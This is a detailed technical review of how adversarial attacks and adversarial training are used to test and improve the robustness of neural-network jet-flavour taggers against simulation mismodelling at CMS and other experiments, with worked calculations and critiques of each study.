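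A ten-step version of FGSM, which changed each momentum by about 1% at most, lowered both figures by about 30%. This attack altered only signal jets and chose a separate shift for each one. Nachman and Shimmin therefore trained a second network to apply one general rule to both signal and background jets, and penalized it for changing the mass, momentum or classifier score of background jets. Under this attack, the 200-number network lost about 25% of its significance and the four-quantity network about 15%. For the 200-number network, perturbed and unperturbed jets agreed within statistical error in a background-rich control region, where physicists would normally check their simulation. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so an experiment would need about 1.8 times as much data to make up for a 25% loss.

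When the researchers stopped training the 200-number network early, once it performed as well as the four-quantity network, the attack had almost no effect on it. They suggest that the extra information a network uses to outperform the standard quantities is more sensitive to small shifts, although some networks with different random starting weights did not fit this pattern.

Nachman and Shimmin call their result "a lower bound for the upper bound". The upper bound is the damage from the worst mismodelling that passes the checks, but an attack may miss this worst case and do less damage. A small loss under attack therefore does not prove that the network is safe. A large loss does not show that the real error is large either, because real mismodelling should do less damage than the worst case.

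### A jet tagger trained on FGSM samples

Stein and colleagues trained their 184-input jet tagger only on FGSM samples made with ε = 0.01, so that it would withstand such attacks. They used 72% of the 11.5 million simulated jets for training, 8% to decide when to stop training and 20% for testing. The network has five hidden layers of 100 units and estimates the probabilities that each jet is bottom, charm or light.

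They tested this tagger and a nominal one by attacking each separately with ε = 0.05, five times the training budget. They limited each shift to a quarter of the input's original value and left whole-number inputs, such as the number of tracks, unchanged.

Adversarial training barely changed performance on nominal jets. The AUC for bottom against light jets was 0.946 for both models, and the AUC for charm against light jets was 0.759 for the nominal model and 0.757 for the adversarially trained one. Under attack, performance on charm against light jets fell by about 21% for the nominal model and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. If these are relative falls in AUC, the attacked AUCs would be about 0.60 and 0.69. Since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the nominal model would have lost about three fifths of its advantage over guessing, and the adversarially trained model about a quarter.

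As nominal training went on, the tagger got better on nominal jets and worse on attacked ones, much as Nachman and Shimmin had found. Adversarial training weakened this trade-off, and for part of the training robustness and nominal performance rose together. In a conference poster, Stein and colleagues describe the trade-off as "not entirely gone". They list PGD attacks and tests on detector data as next steps.

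Stein and colleagues checked for label leaking because they used FGSM both to train and to test the tagger. They found none, since the tagger did worse on attacked jets than on nominal ones. That check would miss weaker leaking, which could make an attack less damaging without making the tagger do better on attacked jets than on nominal ones.

Shifts that do not depend on either tagger provide better evidence. When Stein and colleagues added random noise, again limited to a quarter of each input's value, the adversarially trained tagger lost about half as much AUC as the nominal one. They also shifted all the inputs up or all down by 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, with larger shifts for inputs that simulations are known to reproduce poorly. The adversarially trained tagger did better in both directions, though its advantage was smaller than under FGSM. It also did better on jets perturbed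 to fool the nominal tagger, but that comparison is tilted in its favour because the perturbations target the nominal tagger's weaknesses.

The noise and the uniform shifts resemble real mismodelling more than FGSM does, but they are crude. For some inputs, Stein and colleagues had no comparison with recorded data, so they assumed a plausible size for the shift. The shifted inputs can also be inconsistent with each other. For example, an attack can move a track away from the collision point without updating the jet-level quantities calculated from that track.

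To find out why adversarial training helped, the researchers looked at how FGSM changes one informative input, the signed distance by which a jet's first track misses the collision point. This distance is usually positive for bottom jets and roughly symmetric around zero for light jets. Against the nominal tagger, FGSM mostly moved light jets towards positive values and bottom jets towards negative ones, the reverse of the real difference. Against the adversarially trained tagger, it moved similar numbers of jets in each direction. The researchers concluded that the loss was probably almost flat around each jet, so no direction was clearly worse than the others.

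In a 2023 follow-up, Stein mapped the loss around one randomly chosen jet, varying its momentum and its angle to the beam by up to half a standard deviation each way on a 500 × 500 grid. The adversarially trained tagger's loss hardly changed with the angle. The nominal tagger's loss varied with both inputs but was lower overall.

One jet and two inputs are weak evidence, especially since training had balanced these inputs across the jet types, so they carried little information about flavour. The loss can also be flat at the original jet but steep nearby, so a many-step attack would better test the tagger's robustness.

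Stein proposes adding a term to the training loss that penalizes the largest relative change in loss within half a standard deviation of each jet. Stein also proposes an attack that keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. If the gradient is (3, 0.1), FGSM moves both inputs equally far, while the new attack would move the first 30 times as far as the second. Stein warns that adversarial tests may favour a defence trained on the same attack.

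### Attacks designed around physicists' checks

Researchers in Bonn and Aachen have since designed attacks to get past physicists' checks. In *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) kept the distribution of each input nearly unchanged but broke the correlations between inputs. Their attack replaces some of an event's input values, each with a random draw from that input's overall distribution. It allows up to 100 attempts to change the predicted class and does not use the gradient.

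They also tested the attack as a source of extra training data. For six tasks, they cut the training set until performance suffered, doubled it with attacked copies and retrained the network. Some versions of the attack raised the AUC on nominal test data for jet tagging, handwritten digits, activity recognition from phone sensors and deaths in intensive care. For a Higgs boson search and a rain forecast, almost every method of adding data lowered the AUC. The attacked copies keep their original labels, which is hard to justify when the attack has redrawn most of an event's inputs.

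A 2025 robustness competition used the same attack to generate test data for a jet-tagging task. The winners trained on correctly labelled samples they had made with that attack, according to *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025). Their success therefore shows resistance to a known attack, but an unknown one could do more damage.

The attack of Bechtle and colleagues also preserves the correlations between pairs of inputs. In one variant, these limits applied only in a control region, and the attack could change other events freely. This variant changed nearly 80% of all predictions, and the control region still looked normal.

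Bechtle and colleagues then trained networks on the attacked events in up to ten rounds, adding new copies to the training set each round. On simulated Higgs boson data, the fooling ratio fell from about 70% to about 20% on average, or to 15% with the best round from each run. Nearly all the test attacks were designed to fool other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The team had first tried attacking the trained networks directly, but found it very hard to build networks that could resist direct attacks.

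Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, took measurement uncertainty into account. For each event, their attack searches for the shifts that minimize

average of (shift / uncertainty)² + (score of the originally predicted class)²

The first term grows with the size of the shifts relative to the uncertainty, so the attack changes the prediction only if it can do so with shifts that are small by this measure. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a common factor shows how large they would have to be before the prediction changes.

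They applied this to IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, where neural networks had helped select seven candidate tau neutrinos. With an uncertainty of 10% on each light signal, the attack changed the network's decision for one candidate. The decisions for the other six changed only at around 100%, an uncertainty that measurements rule out. In simulation, 10% or less was typically enough to change the decision for wrongly selected events, while correctly selected ones needed much more. IceCube had expected 0.5 background events in its selection, which gives a 39% chance of at least one, so it is unsurprising that the decision for one candidate changed at 10%.

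The attack also lowered the AUC of DeepJet, a CMS tagger with more than 600 inputs, from 0.932 to 0.887 by shifting the inputs very slightly. This drop has no direct physical meaning because the researchers lacked realistic uncertainties for the inputs. Among 200 jets that DeepJet had classified as bottom with at least 87% confidence, the misclassified ones were again easier to change. The attack can take several seconds per event, and Flek, Janik and colleagues left its use in training for later work.

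### An attack within measurement uncertainty

*MiniFool* can shift the same input in the same direction in many events, which would visibly change that input's distribution. In their 2026 paper, *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, Flek and colleagues set out to prevent this. They gave each input an uncertainty σ proportional to its size, such as 2% for momentum and 0.1% for angles in two of their three tasks, and allowed no shift larger than 3σ. Within those limits, a form of PGD maximizes

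cross-entropy loss − 0.5 × χ² − 0.5 × average of z²

The first term rewards wrong predictions. In the second, χ² measures how far each input's distribution has moved from the original. In the third, z is the shift of an input divided by its σ, so the term penalizes larger shifts more.

The attack also multiplies each step by exp(−z²/2), so the steps shrink as an input moves away from its starting value. For a jet with a momentum of 100 GeV (a unit physicists use for both energy and momentum), σ is 2 GeV and the limits are 94 and 106 GeV. The next step is 61% of its full length after a shift of 2 GeV, 14% after 4 GeV and 1% after 6 GeV.

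The third term has the same value whether every event shifts up by 1σ or half shift up and half shift down by 1σ, although Flek and colleagues say that it discourages one-sided shifts. The balance between upward and downward shifts must therefore come mostly from the χ² term.

As a further check, they trained a second classifier to tell nominal events from attacked ones. For the task of separating top quark pairs from W boson pairs, its AUC was 0.495 ± 0.002, no better than guessing. This shows that the attack makes no obvious change to the events. The two sets cannot be identical, though, because the original network's AUC fell on the attacked events, so its scores must have shifted in at least one class. If the scores follow bell curves and both classes shifted equally, the scores alone could separate nominal from attacked signal events with an AUC of about 0.52. The paper describes the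 check as using signal events in this task, but elsewhere it refers to both classes combined, in which case opposite shifts could partly cancel.

The three tasks differ in the network and the amount of data:

| Task | Network | Weights | Simulated events or jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quark pairs or W boson pairs | Fully connected, 12 inputs | about 7,000 | 100,000 |
| Quark jet or gluon jet | Graph network, up to 50 tracks | about 100,000 | 50,000 |
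| Missing energy above or below 60 GeV | Transformer, all charged tracks | about 400,000 | 150,000 |

Missing energy is a sign of particles that the detector cannot record, such as neutrinos. Physicists infer it from an imbalance in momentum perpendicular to the beam.

The uncertainties in the missing-energy task are less realistic than those in the other two tasks. The attack can change a track's momentum by 4% per σ along one axis perpendicular to the beam, but by only 0.1% along the other. Flek and colleagues wanted to avoid artificial changes to the momentum balance. But a 4% change along one axis turns a track midway between the two by about 0.02 radians, roughly 25 times the angular uncertainty that the other tasks would allow for the same track.

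### Performance before and after retraining

For each task, Flek and colleagues compared simple threshold selections with networks trained on nominal events, on attacked events, or on both. They used 80% of the events for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The errors in the table show the spread over repeated trainings.

| Task | Training | AUC on nominal events | AUC on attacked events |
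|---|---|---|---|
| Top or W pairs | Nominal | 0.842 ± 0.001 | 0.815 ± 0.001 |
| | Adversarial-only | 0.824 ± 0.003 | 0.834 ± 0.008 |
| | Mixed | 0.840 ± 0.001 | 0.846 ± 0.006 |
| Quark or gluon | Nominal | 0.704 ± 0.002 | 0.692 ± 0.002 |
| | Adversarial-only | 0.688 ± 0.005 | 0.698 ± 0.007 |
| | Mixed | 0.716 ± 0.004 | 0.714 ± 0.003 |
| Missing energy | Nominal | 0.668 ± 0.003 | 0.658 ± 0.003 |
| | Adversarial-only | 0.657 ± 0.003 | 0.648 ± 0.003 |
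| | Mixed | 0.660 ± 0.003 | 0.666 ± 0.003 |

The attack lowered the AUC of all three nominal networks. The AUC fell by 0.027 ± 0.001 for top or W pairs, where the evidence is clearest, and by 0.010 ± 0.004 for missing energy, where it is weakest. A different attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's method, had a similar effect on the first task, lowering the AUC to 0.822.

Flek and colleagues conclude that retraining "reduces, but does not entirely eliminate" the problem. For mixed training, however, their results show no clear remaining loss of performance. The differences between nominal and attacked events are at most 1.5 times their uncertainties, and in two of the three tasks the network did slightly better on the attacked events.

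The evidence that mixed training reduced the loss also varies. If the errors are independent, the gap narrowed by 0.033 ± 0.006 for top or W pairs, 0.016 ± 0.006 for missing energy and 0.010 ± 0.006 for quark or gluon jets. The last figure is less than twice its error. These errors may be too large, because the nominal and attacked test sets contain versions of the same events and their results tend to rise and fall together.

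Mixed training did not consistently change performance on nominal events. It raised the AUC for quark or gluon jets by 0.012 and made little difference for top or W pairs. For missing energy, the transformer's AUC fell from 0.668 to 0.660, a drop of about twice the combined error, and its signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection fell from 49.0% to 48.0%. Mixed training made the transformer more stable under this attack, but probably somewhat worse on nominal events.

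The simple threshold selections barely changed under attack. For top or W pairs, their signal efficiency was 39.4% with and without the attack, while the nominal network's fell from 60.0% to 58.0% at the same background rejection. But the attack followed the network's gradient and did not target the thresholds. An attack on the selections could move jets from just above a momentum threshold to just below it.

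Even under attack, the network kept far more signal than the thresholds did. The comparison for quark and gluon jets is especially weak, because the threshold selection accepted 57.1% of quark jets and 50.9% of gluon jets, not much better than chance. One of its conditions requires a measure of how unevenly the tracks share momentum to be below 2.5, but the measure as defined in the paper can never exceed 1, so the condition has no effect.

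### Old attacks on retrained networks

The retrained networks do not appear to have faced new attacks, since Flek and colleagues report none. For each task, they attacked the nominal network once, split the resulting events into training, validation and test sets, and used the same attacked test events for every network.

The results therefore show that retraining corrected weaknesses of the nominal network, but not whether it created new ones. Stein and colleagues attacked each tagger separately, so their evidence of robustness is stronger on this point, even though FGSM is a weaker attack. Bechtle and colleagues' difficulty with direct attacks is another reason to expect that new attacks would do more damage.

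Label leaking could explain part of the improvement, because the attack uses the true label and the attacked training and test events come from the same nominal network. In four of the six retraining results, the AUC was higher on attacked events than on nominal ones, which is the usual sign of leaking. The differences are only 1 to 1.5 times their errors, so chance could also explain them. An attack based on the network's own predictions, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend, would help show whether leaking contributed.

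The larger training set is another possible explanation, because mixed training used twice as many events. If the network and batch size stay the same, each pass through the data also includes twice as many weight updates. Bechtle and colleagues saw a similar benefit from adding attacked copies after they cut their Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000. The AUC on nominal events rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average.

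Extra data could explain the higher nominal AUC for quark or gluon jets, the task with the smallest dataset. It is less likely to explain the smaller gap between nominal and attacked events, because adversarial-only training closed that gap in two tasks without adding events. For missing energy, adversarial-only training left the gap at 0.010 and only mixed training closed it, so the larger training set may have mattered more there. Training on nominal events plus randomly shifted copies would separate the effect of the attack from that of more data.

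### The performance shift as a systematic uncertainty

Physicists add a systematic uncertainty to a measurement to allow for errors that more data would not remove, such as mismodelling. Flek and colleagues propose using attacks to estimate the part that comes from the network:

1. Train the network on nominal events.
2. Set the uncertainty of each input from what is known about the detector, without adjusting it to make the attack stronger.
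3. Attack the network and check that distributions, correlations and a second classifier reveal no clear difference.
4. Measure how much the network's performance changes on the attacked events.

Suppose a physicist selects 1,000 top-pair events and, ignoring background, divides by the signal efficiency to estimate how many the collisions produced. The nominal efficiency of 60.0% gives 1,667 events, and the efficiency under attack of 58.0% gives 1,724. The attack would therefore add an uncertainty of about 3.4% to the measurement.

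Flek and colleagues call this a conservative estimate and stress that it does not show that a real bias exists. A different attack may have a larger effect, so the estimate is not a strict upper limit. Their alternative attack on the same network lowered the signal efficiency by 2.8 percentage points instead of 2.0, which would raise the uncertainty in this example from 3.4% to 4.9%.

The estimate is also hard to combine with other uncertainties. Physicists usually quote a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 68%. An attack searches for the most harmful shifts, and the probability that real errors would combine in the same way is unknown. Some of the 2% uncertainty in momentum may also already be included in the measurement's other uncertainties, so adding the attack result could count it twice.

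Retraining can make the uncertainty estimate misleadingly small. If physicists test a retrained network on the old attacked events, its performance may barely shift even though a new attack could still succeed. They would then report a smaller uncertainty for a network that may be no more robust. To avoid this, they would have to run a new attack on every retrained version.

Bechtle and colleagues propose adding an uncertainty only when necessary. They train a second network to detect attacked events, then remove the events it catches and calculate the fooling ratio from the rest. In their Higgs test, this lowered the ratio to between 5% and 8%. Their detector succeeded, unlike that of Flek and colleagues, probably because the attack it was tested on could change individual events much more.

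The remaining fooling ratio measures changed predictions, so physicists would have to convert it into an effect on their measurement before comparing it with the known physical uncertainties. If the effect is within those uncertainties, and the detector flags similar shares of simulated and recorded events, they would add no further uncertainty. Otherwise, they should first look for a missing physical cause and add an uncertainty only if they find none.

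Both proposals cover only the kinds of error the attack can imitate. The attack of Flek and colleagues discourages shifts in a common direction, but a miscalibrated detector can slightly overestimate every jet's energy. Physicists already test for such errors by shifting all the energies together, so the attack can only supplement those tests. It also starts from measurement uncertainties and does not model errors in the simulated physics, such as how quarks and gluons turn into jets. Those errors may matter more, since *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging* (2025) cites an ATLAS study that found classifiers more sensitive to uncertainties in the physics than to uncertainties in the detector.

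## From simulation to recorded detector data

Attacks on simulated jets only imitate mismodelling, so the real test of a tagger is on recorded jets. Recorded jets have no labels, so physicists cannot count a tagger's mistakes directly. Instead, they select collisions in which the other particles indicate the jet's probable flavour, then compare the tagger's scores on those jets with its scores on simulated jets that pass the same selection.

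### Jets of a probable flavour

Stein (2022), in *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, used three such selections on collisions that CMS recorded in 2017:

- **Light jets:** two isolated muons of opposite charge whose combined mass is close to that of a Z boson, plus at least one jet. Most jets produced alongside a Z boson are light.
- **Charm jets:** an isolated electron or muon and missing energy, which together suggest a decaying W boson, plus a jet with another muon inside it.
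- **Bottom jets:** a decaying W boson, a jet with a muon inside it and additional jets, a pattern typical of top quark pairs.

The charm selection also subtracts same-sign events from opposite-sign events. A W boson and a charm quark produced together have charges of opposite sign, and so do the electrons or muons they decay into. Many background processes produce same-sign and opposite-sign pairs about equally often, so the subtraction removes most of that background. It also increases the random errors and can leave a histogram bin with a negative count. Stein left such bins out of the comparison.

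CMS (2024) used five event selections for collisions from 2022 and 2023. Two select different kinds of top-pair event, which provide bottom jets, and one of these also provides charm jets. Events with a W boson and a charm quark provide more charm jets. Light jets come from events with a muon or electron pair plus jets, and from events made up only of jets.

Physicists then sort the jets in each selection into bins by score and divide the recorded count in each bin by the simulated count. A ratio of 1 in every bin means the counts agree exactly. If the ratio in the charm selection falls as the charm score rises, the tagger recognizes fewer recorded charm jets than the simulation predicts.

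### A worked correction

*Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm* (De Moor, 2024) defines a separate scale factor for each flavour at a given score threshold. The scale factor is the ratio of efficiency in recorded data to efficiency in simulation. Because every selection includes some jets of other flavours, physicists first have to subtract those jets.

Suppose a selection contains 10,000 recorded jets, estimated from simulation to be 9,000 bottom jets and 1,000 light jets. At the chosen threshold, 6,800 jets pass. If 1% of light jets pass, 10 of the 6,800 are light and 6,790 are bottom, so the efficiency for bottom jets is 6,790/9,000, or 75.4%. If the efficiency in simulation is 80%, the scale factor is 0.754/0.80, or 0.943.

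A physicist then assigns a weight of 0.943 to each simulated bottom jet that passes and a weight of (1 − 0.754)/(1 − 0.80), or 1.23, to each one that fails, which keeps the total number of bottom jets the same.

The scale factor still depends on the simulation through the estimated mix of flavours. If the sample really contained 1,200 light jets, the efficiency would be 77.1% and the scale factor 0.964. That is a change of about 2%, or more than 4% in a measurement that requires two tagged bottom jets. Detector conditions change over time, so physicists have to repeat the calibration. Sarkar (2024) presents scale factors for 2022 and 2023.

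Stein hopes that adversarial training will reduce the uncertainties on scale factors. Smaller uncertainties matter more than factors closer to 1, because the correction removes a known difference. For example, a factor of 0.90 known to within 1% is more useful than a factor of 1.00 known to within 5%.

### DeepJet in simulation

Stein applied adversarial training to DeepJet, CMS's main tagger at the time. DeepJet takes 613 inputs per jet, describing up to 25 charged particles, 25 neutral particles, four points where particles decayed, and some properties of the whole jet. Training used FGSM samples with ε = 0.01, scaled to the spread of each input. Each input changed by at most 20% of its original value, and whole-number inputs and empty slots stayed the same.

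The test on simulated jets used the same attack and the same ε. The table gives the AUC for each pair of flavours.

| Jets to separate | Training | Nominal jets | Attacked jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom from light | Nominal | 0.963 | 0.886 |
| | Adversarial | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| Charm from bottom | Nominal | 0.897 | 0.722 |
| | Adversarial | 0.884 | 0.817 |
| Charm from light | Nominal | 0.774 | 0.577 |
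| | Adversarial | 0.763 | 0.649 |

Adversarial training lowered DeepJet's AUC on nominal jets by 0.003 for bottom against light and by 0.011 to 0.013 for the two charm comparisons. The smaller tagger of Stein and colleagues had lost almost nothing. DeepJet was also easier to attack, which Stein attributes to its several hundred additional inputs. An attack with ε = 0.01 degraded the nominal DeepJet more than one with ε = 0.05 had degraded the smaller nominal tagger.

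### Agreement with the 2017 data

To compare the two versions of DeepJet on recorded jets, Stein used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Let P and Q be the shares of recorded and simulated jets in each bin, and let M be the average of P and Q. The divergence is

½ × sum over bins of P × log(P/M) + ½ × sum over bins of Q × log(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 for identical histograms. If 50% of recorded jets and 54% of simulated jets fall in the upper of two bins, it is 0.0008 with natural logarithms. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the difference, so halving every difference cuts it to a quarter.

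Each of the three selections gave one divergence for each of three scores. No attack took place at this stage.

| Selection | Score | Nominal training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Bottom against light | 0.000358 | 0.000063 | −82% |
| | Charm against bottom | 0.000353 | 0.000058 | −84% |
| | Charm against light | 0.000947 | 0.000466 | −51% |
| Charm | Bottom against light | 0.002632 | 0.001887 | −28% |
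| | Charm against bottom | 0.002350 | 0.003074 | +31% |
| | Charm against light | 0.002263 | 0.001766 | −22% |
| Bottom | Bottom against light | 0.003506 | 0.003329 | −5% |
| | Charm against bottom | 0.002528 | 0.003005 | +19% |
| | Charm against light | 0.004820 | 0.002924 | −39% |

Agreement improved in seven of the nine comparisons. The improvement is largest for light jets, though squaring exaggerates it. If the logarithms are natural, the drop from 0.000358 to 0.000063 means the typical difference between recorded and simulated counts fell from about 5% of a bin's content to about 2%. The worst change, for charm jets, was an increase from 0.002350 to 0.003074, or from about 14% to 16%.

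Stein gives no uncertainties for these divergences, and chance alone produces a value above zero. With 5,000 recorded jets in 20 bins and a much larger simulated sample, chance would produce a divergence of about 0.0005. The 5% improvement for bottom jets could therefore be noise. Chance is unlikely to explain the two largest improvements, because the adversarially trained tagger reached about 0.00006 on the same light jets, so random errors in that sample must be small. The nine results are also not independent, because each jet's three scores come from the same network.

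### Why charm jets agreed less well

In the charm selection, the nominal tagger's ratio of recorded to simulated jets fell towards high scores for charm against light, a sign that the tagger performed worse on recorded jets. Adversarial training made this ratio nearly flat. For charm against bottom, the adversarially trained tagger's ratio rose towards high scores, so a larger share of recorded charm jets than of simulated ones passed a high threshold. Stein concludes that the divergence grew because the tagger did better on recorded jets than on simulated ones, and describes the result as close to an over-correction.

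This explanation is plausible, but a rising ratio does not prove that the tagger improved on recorded jets. Suppose nominal training gives a charm efficiency of 40% in simulation and 36% in recorded data, while adversarial training gives 34% and 36%. The ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.06 because the efficiency falls in simulation, but the tagger finds no more charm jets in recorded data. Even if it did, it might also accept more bottom jets at the same threshold. To show an improvement, physicists would have to compare charm efficiencies at a fixed rate of bottom jets mistagged as charm, with the efficiencies and the mistag rate both measured in recorded data.

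Stein doubts that one ε suits every flavour. An ε of 0.01 was almost ideal for light jets but slightly too large for charm jets, and the bottom selection still showed slopes in the ratios. Stein suggests choosing a separate ε for each flavour, guided by further comparisons with data. Stein also thinks mismodelling is unlikely to follow the loss gradient, so the design of the attack does not explain the improved agreement.

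### Agreement and accuracy

A tagger that gives every jet the same score shows perfect agreement between recorded data and simulation, but it cannot distinguish one type of jet from another. Any method that makes a network less sensitive to its inputs tends to move it toward such a constant score, so better agreement means little without a measure of performance.

Suppose three taggers each accept 1% of recorded light jets. Their efficiencies for simulated bottom jets are 80%, 74% and 70%, and their scale factors are 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00, so in recorded data they find 72%, 74% and 70% of bottom jets. The first tagger has the worst agreement between simulation and recorded data, but it still finds more of the recorded bottom jets than the third.

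For light jets, DeepJet's agreement improved greatly, while its AUC for bottom against light fell by only 0.003. That is a good tradeoff, but adversarial training may not be the only way to get it. Nachman and Shimmin found that stopping training early made a network much less vulnerable. Stopping nominal DeepJet training once the AUC reached 0.960 would show how much of the improved agreement comes from having a slightly weaker tagger.

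Disagreement can also arise outside the tagger. If the simulation contains too few bottom jets, for example, the overall distribution of scores will be wrong even if the tagger treats recorded and simulated jets of each flavour identically. Both versions of DeepJet were evaluated on the same selections, so such errors affect both, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Why FGSM failed on a larger tagger

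De Moor next tried the method on Particle Transformer, a network that compares every pair of particles in a jet. It has about 1.06 million weights, four times as many as DeepJet. In simulation, at a threshold that accepts 1% of charm jets, its nominal version found 63.3% of bottom jets, compared with 55.2% for DeepJet.

FGSM training failed on this network. De Moor attributes the failure to catastrophic overfitting, but unlike in the usual image results, accuracy on nominal jets fell too. Changing ε and the learning rate did not help.

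FGSM also suits jets less well than photographs. Pixels share the same units and range, while a jet's inputs include distances, angles and momenta. Scaling each step to the input's spread, as Stein did for DeepJet, accounts for the different units, but FGSM still uses only the sign of each gradient.

PGD might have avoided the overfitting, but it was too slow. Nominal training of Particle Transformer took about a day, and De Moor estimated that six attack steps would extend this to about a week, the most the available computers allowed. Published studies typically use PGD with 20 to 40 steps.

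### The normed-gradient attacks

The replacement was a one-step attack that, like the one Stein proposed in 2023, uses the sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs. Stein's doctoral thesis, *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024), introduced this normed gradient method (NGM) to particle physics, and De Moor helped develop it. For input i, the shift is

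ε × sᵢ × gᵢ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input, and sᵢ is the input's standard deviation, excluding the most extreme 10% of values. De Moor then removed sᵢ to make a second version, the rectified normed gradient method (R-NGM).

Suppose a jet has two inputs with gradients 3 and 4, so the square root of the sum of their squares is 5. With ε = 0.002, R-NGM shifts the inputs by 0.0012 and 0.0016, a shift of total length 0.002. FGSM with the same ε would shift both by 0.002. If the inputs have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, NGM with ε = 0.01 shifts them by 0.003 and 0.016.

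De Moor argues that the gradient indicates how important each input is, so R-NGM concentrates on the inputs that matter most to the tagger. But the gradient also depends on each input's units. Recording a distance in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its values ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller, which weakens the attack on that input.

The values of ε for the different attacks are not comparable. In R-NGM, ε limits the length of the whole shift, while in FGSM it sets the size of the change to each input. For 400 inputs on a common scale, FGSM with ε = 0.01 makes a shift of length 0.01 × √400 = 0.2, a hundred times the maximum that R-NGM allows with ε = 0.002. The inputs of the two taggers do not share one scale, so this comparison is rough, but R-NGM probably trains against much smaller changes.

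### A loss with nominal and adversarial jets

De Moor also stopped training only on adversarial jets. In half of the training steps, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on nominal jets. In the other half, it is

cross-entropy on the attacked jet + λ × KL(nominal prediction, attacked prediction)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the attack leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and grows as the predictions with and without the attack move apart. This second term comes from TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, but TRADES computes its cross-entropy on the nominal input.

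Suppose a two-class tagger gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, and an attack lowers it to 0.6. The cross-entropy on the attacked jet is 0.511 and the KL term is 0.092, so with λ = 1 the loss is 0.603. The cross-entropy on the nominal jet is 0.223.

De Moor set λ to 1 after finding that its value made little difference until it reached about 50, when training failed. De Moor split training evenly between nominal and adversarial steps because computing time was limited, so another ratio might work better.

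For each attack, De Moor chose the largest ε that did not reduce nominal performance, so the two adversarially trained versions of Particle Transformer matched the nominally trained one on nominal jets. Both outperformed it under FGSM, NGM and R-NGM attacks. The version trained with R-NGM gave the best results overall and performed about as well under NGM attacks as the version trained on them.

The average length of the loss gradient fell as well, with one exception:

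| Training | Charged particles | Neutral particles | Decay points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0588 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 |
| NGM | 0.0110 | 0.0152 | 0.0006 |
| R-NGM | 0.0059 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

De Moor suspects that NGM's scaling suits the neutral-particle inputs badly.

Small gradients can be a sign of gradient masking, so De Moor also attacked the robust networks with samples made against the nominal network. These samples did less damage than direct attacks, while under masking they would often have done more. The test is reassuring but incomplete, because every attack took a single step. A many-step attack was too slow for training but would be practical for a test on a few thousand jets.

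### Errors that the attacks cannot imitate

Normed-gradient attacks assume that the loss is nearly linear around each jet. De Moor suggests that attacks that also account for curvature might do better, but has not tested them.

More fundamentally, the attacks change the measured properties of the particles in a jet but cannot add or remove particles. If the simulation is wrong about how a quark turns into particles, recorded jets may contain different numbers and types of particles from simulated ones. De Moor says that no adversarial attack can capture this kind of error. The earlier guarantee for new data does not cover such jets, because they have no simulated partner within the budget.

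The choice of ε is also conservative. De Moor based it on what the tagger could tolerate without losing nominal performance, not on the size of the mismodelling. The thesis proposes matching ε to the errors seen in important inputs, such as the distance by which a track misses the collision point. This could worsen performance in simulation but improve it on recorded jets. The tagger would need calibration with either choice of ε.

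### RobustParT and UParT

CMS has put two adversarially trained taggers into use. The first, RobustParT, is a Particle Transformer trained with NGM. *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* describes it as the first adversarially robust algorithm included in the official reconstruction software of a high-energy particle detector. The second, UParT, is trained with R-NGM. It also identifies tau leptons and strange-quark jets and estimates each jet's energy.

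CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares these taggers with DeepJet and ParticleNet, a network that CMS trained without adversarial samples. The table gives the share of simulated bottom jets that each tagger correctly tags when it mistags a fixed share of all other jets.

| Tagger | 10% accepted | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
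| DeepJet | 93.6% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 48.5% |
| RobustParT | 90.9% | 81.7% | 68.7% | 64.3% | 53.0% |
| ParticleNet | 95.2% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 65.0% | 51.2% |
| UParT v1 | 95.1% | 85.4% | 71.8% | 67.3% | 56.5% |
| UParT v2 | 95.5% | 85.9% | 73.4% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

RobustParT did worse than DeepJet at the two loosest thresholds and better at the three tightest. In De Moor's tests, the nominal Particle Transformer beat DeepJet at all three thresholds, from 10% to 0.1%, against both light and charm jets. Adversarial training may therefore have reduced RobustParT's performance somewhat, and De Moor calls its training setup suboptimal. But the two sets of tests used different simulated jets, and the networks may have differed in other ways.

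No comparison in the table isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the table includes no nominal tagger with the same architecture as RobustParT or UParT. Comparing the two versions of UParT does not isolate it either, since both use adversarial training. Version 2 finds more bottom jets, but this can be explained by other changes: it has 5.7 million weights instead of 2 million, was trained on 70 million jets instead of 35 million, and uses a different optimizer.

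De Moor trained a nominal UParT under the same conditions as the first version. The two performed equally well on nominal simulated jets, but the adversarially trained one was more robust to NGM and R-NGM attacks.

### UParT on recorded collisions

The same pair of networks provides the best-controlled evidence from recorded data since the DeepJet study. De Moor applied both networks to 2022 collisions with an electron, a muon and jets, which come mostly from top quark pairs, and compared the bottom scores in recorded and simulated data before any calibration. The adversarially trained network's scores agreed better with simulation, both at low values and close to 1.

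At low scores, adversarially trained UParT had a larger advantage over nominal UParT than over ParticleNet, so nominal UParT seems to have agreed less well with the data there than the older ParticleNet did. In this case, the more powerful tagger was more sensitive to mismodelling, and adversarial training appears to have more than compensated for it.

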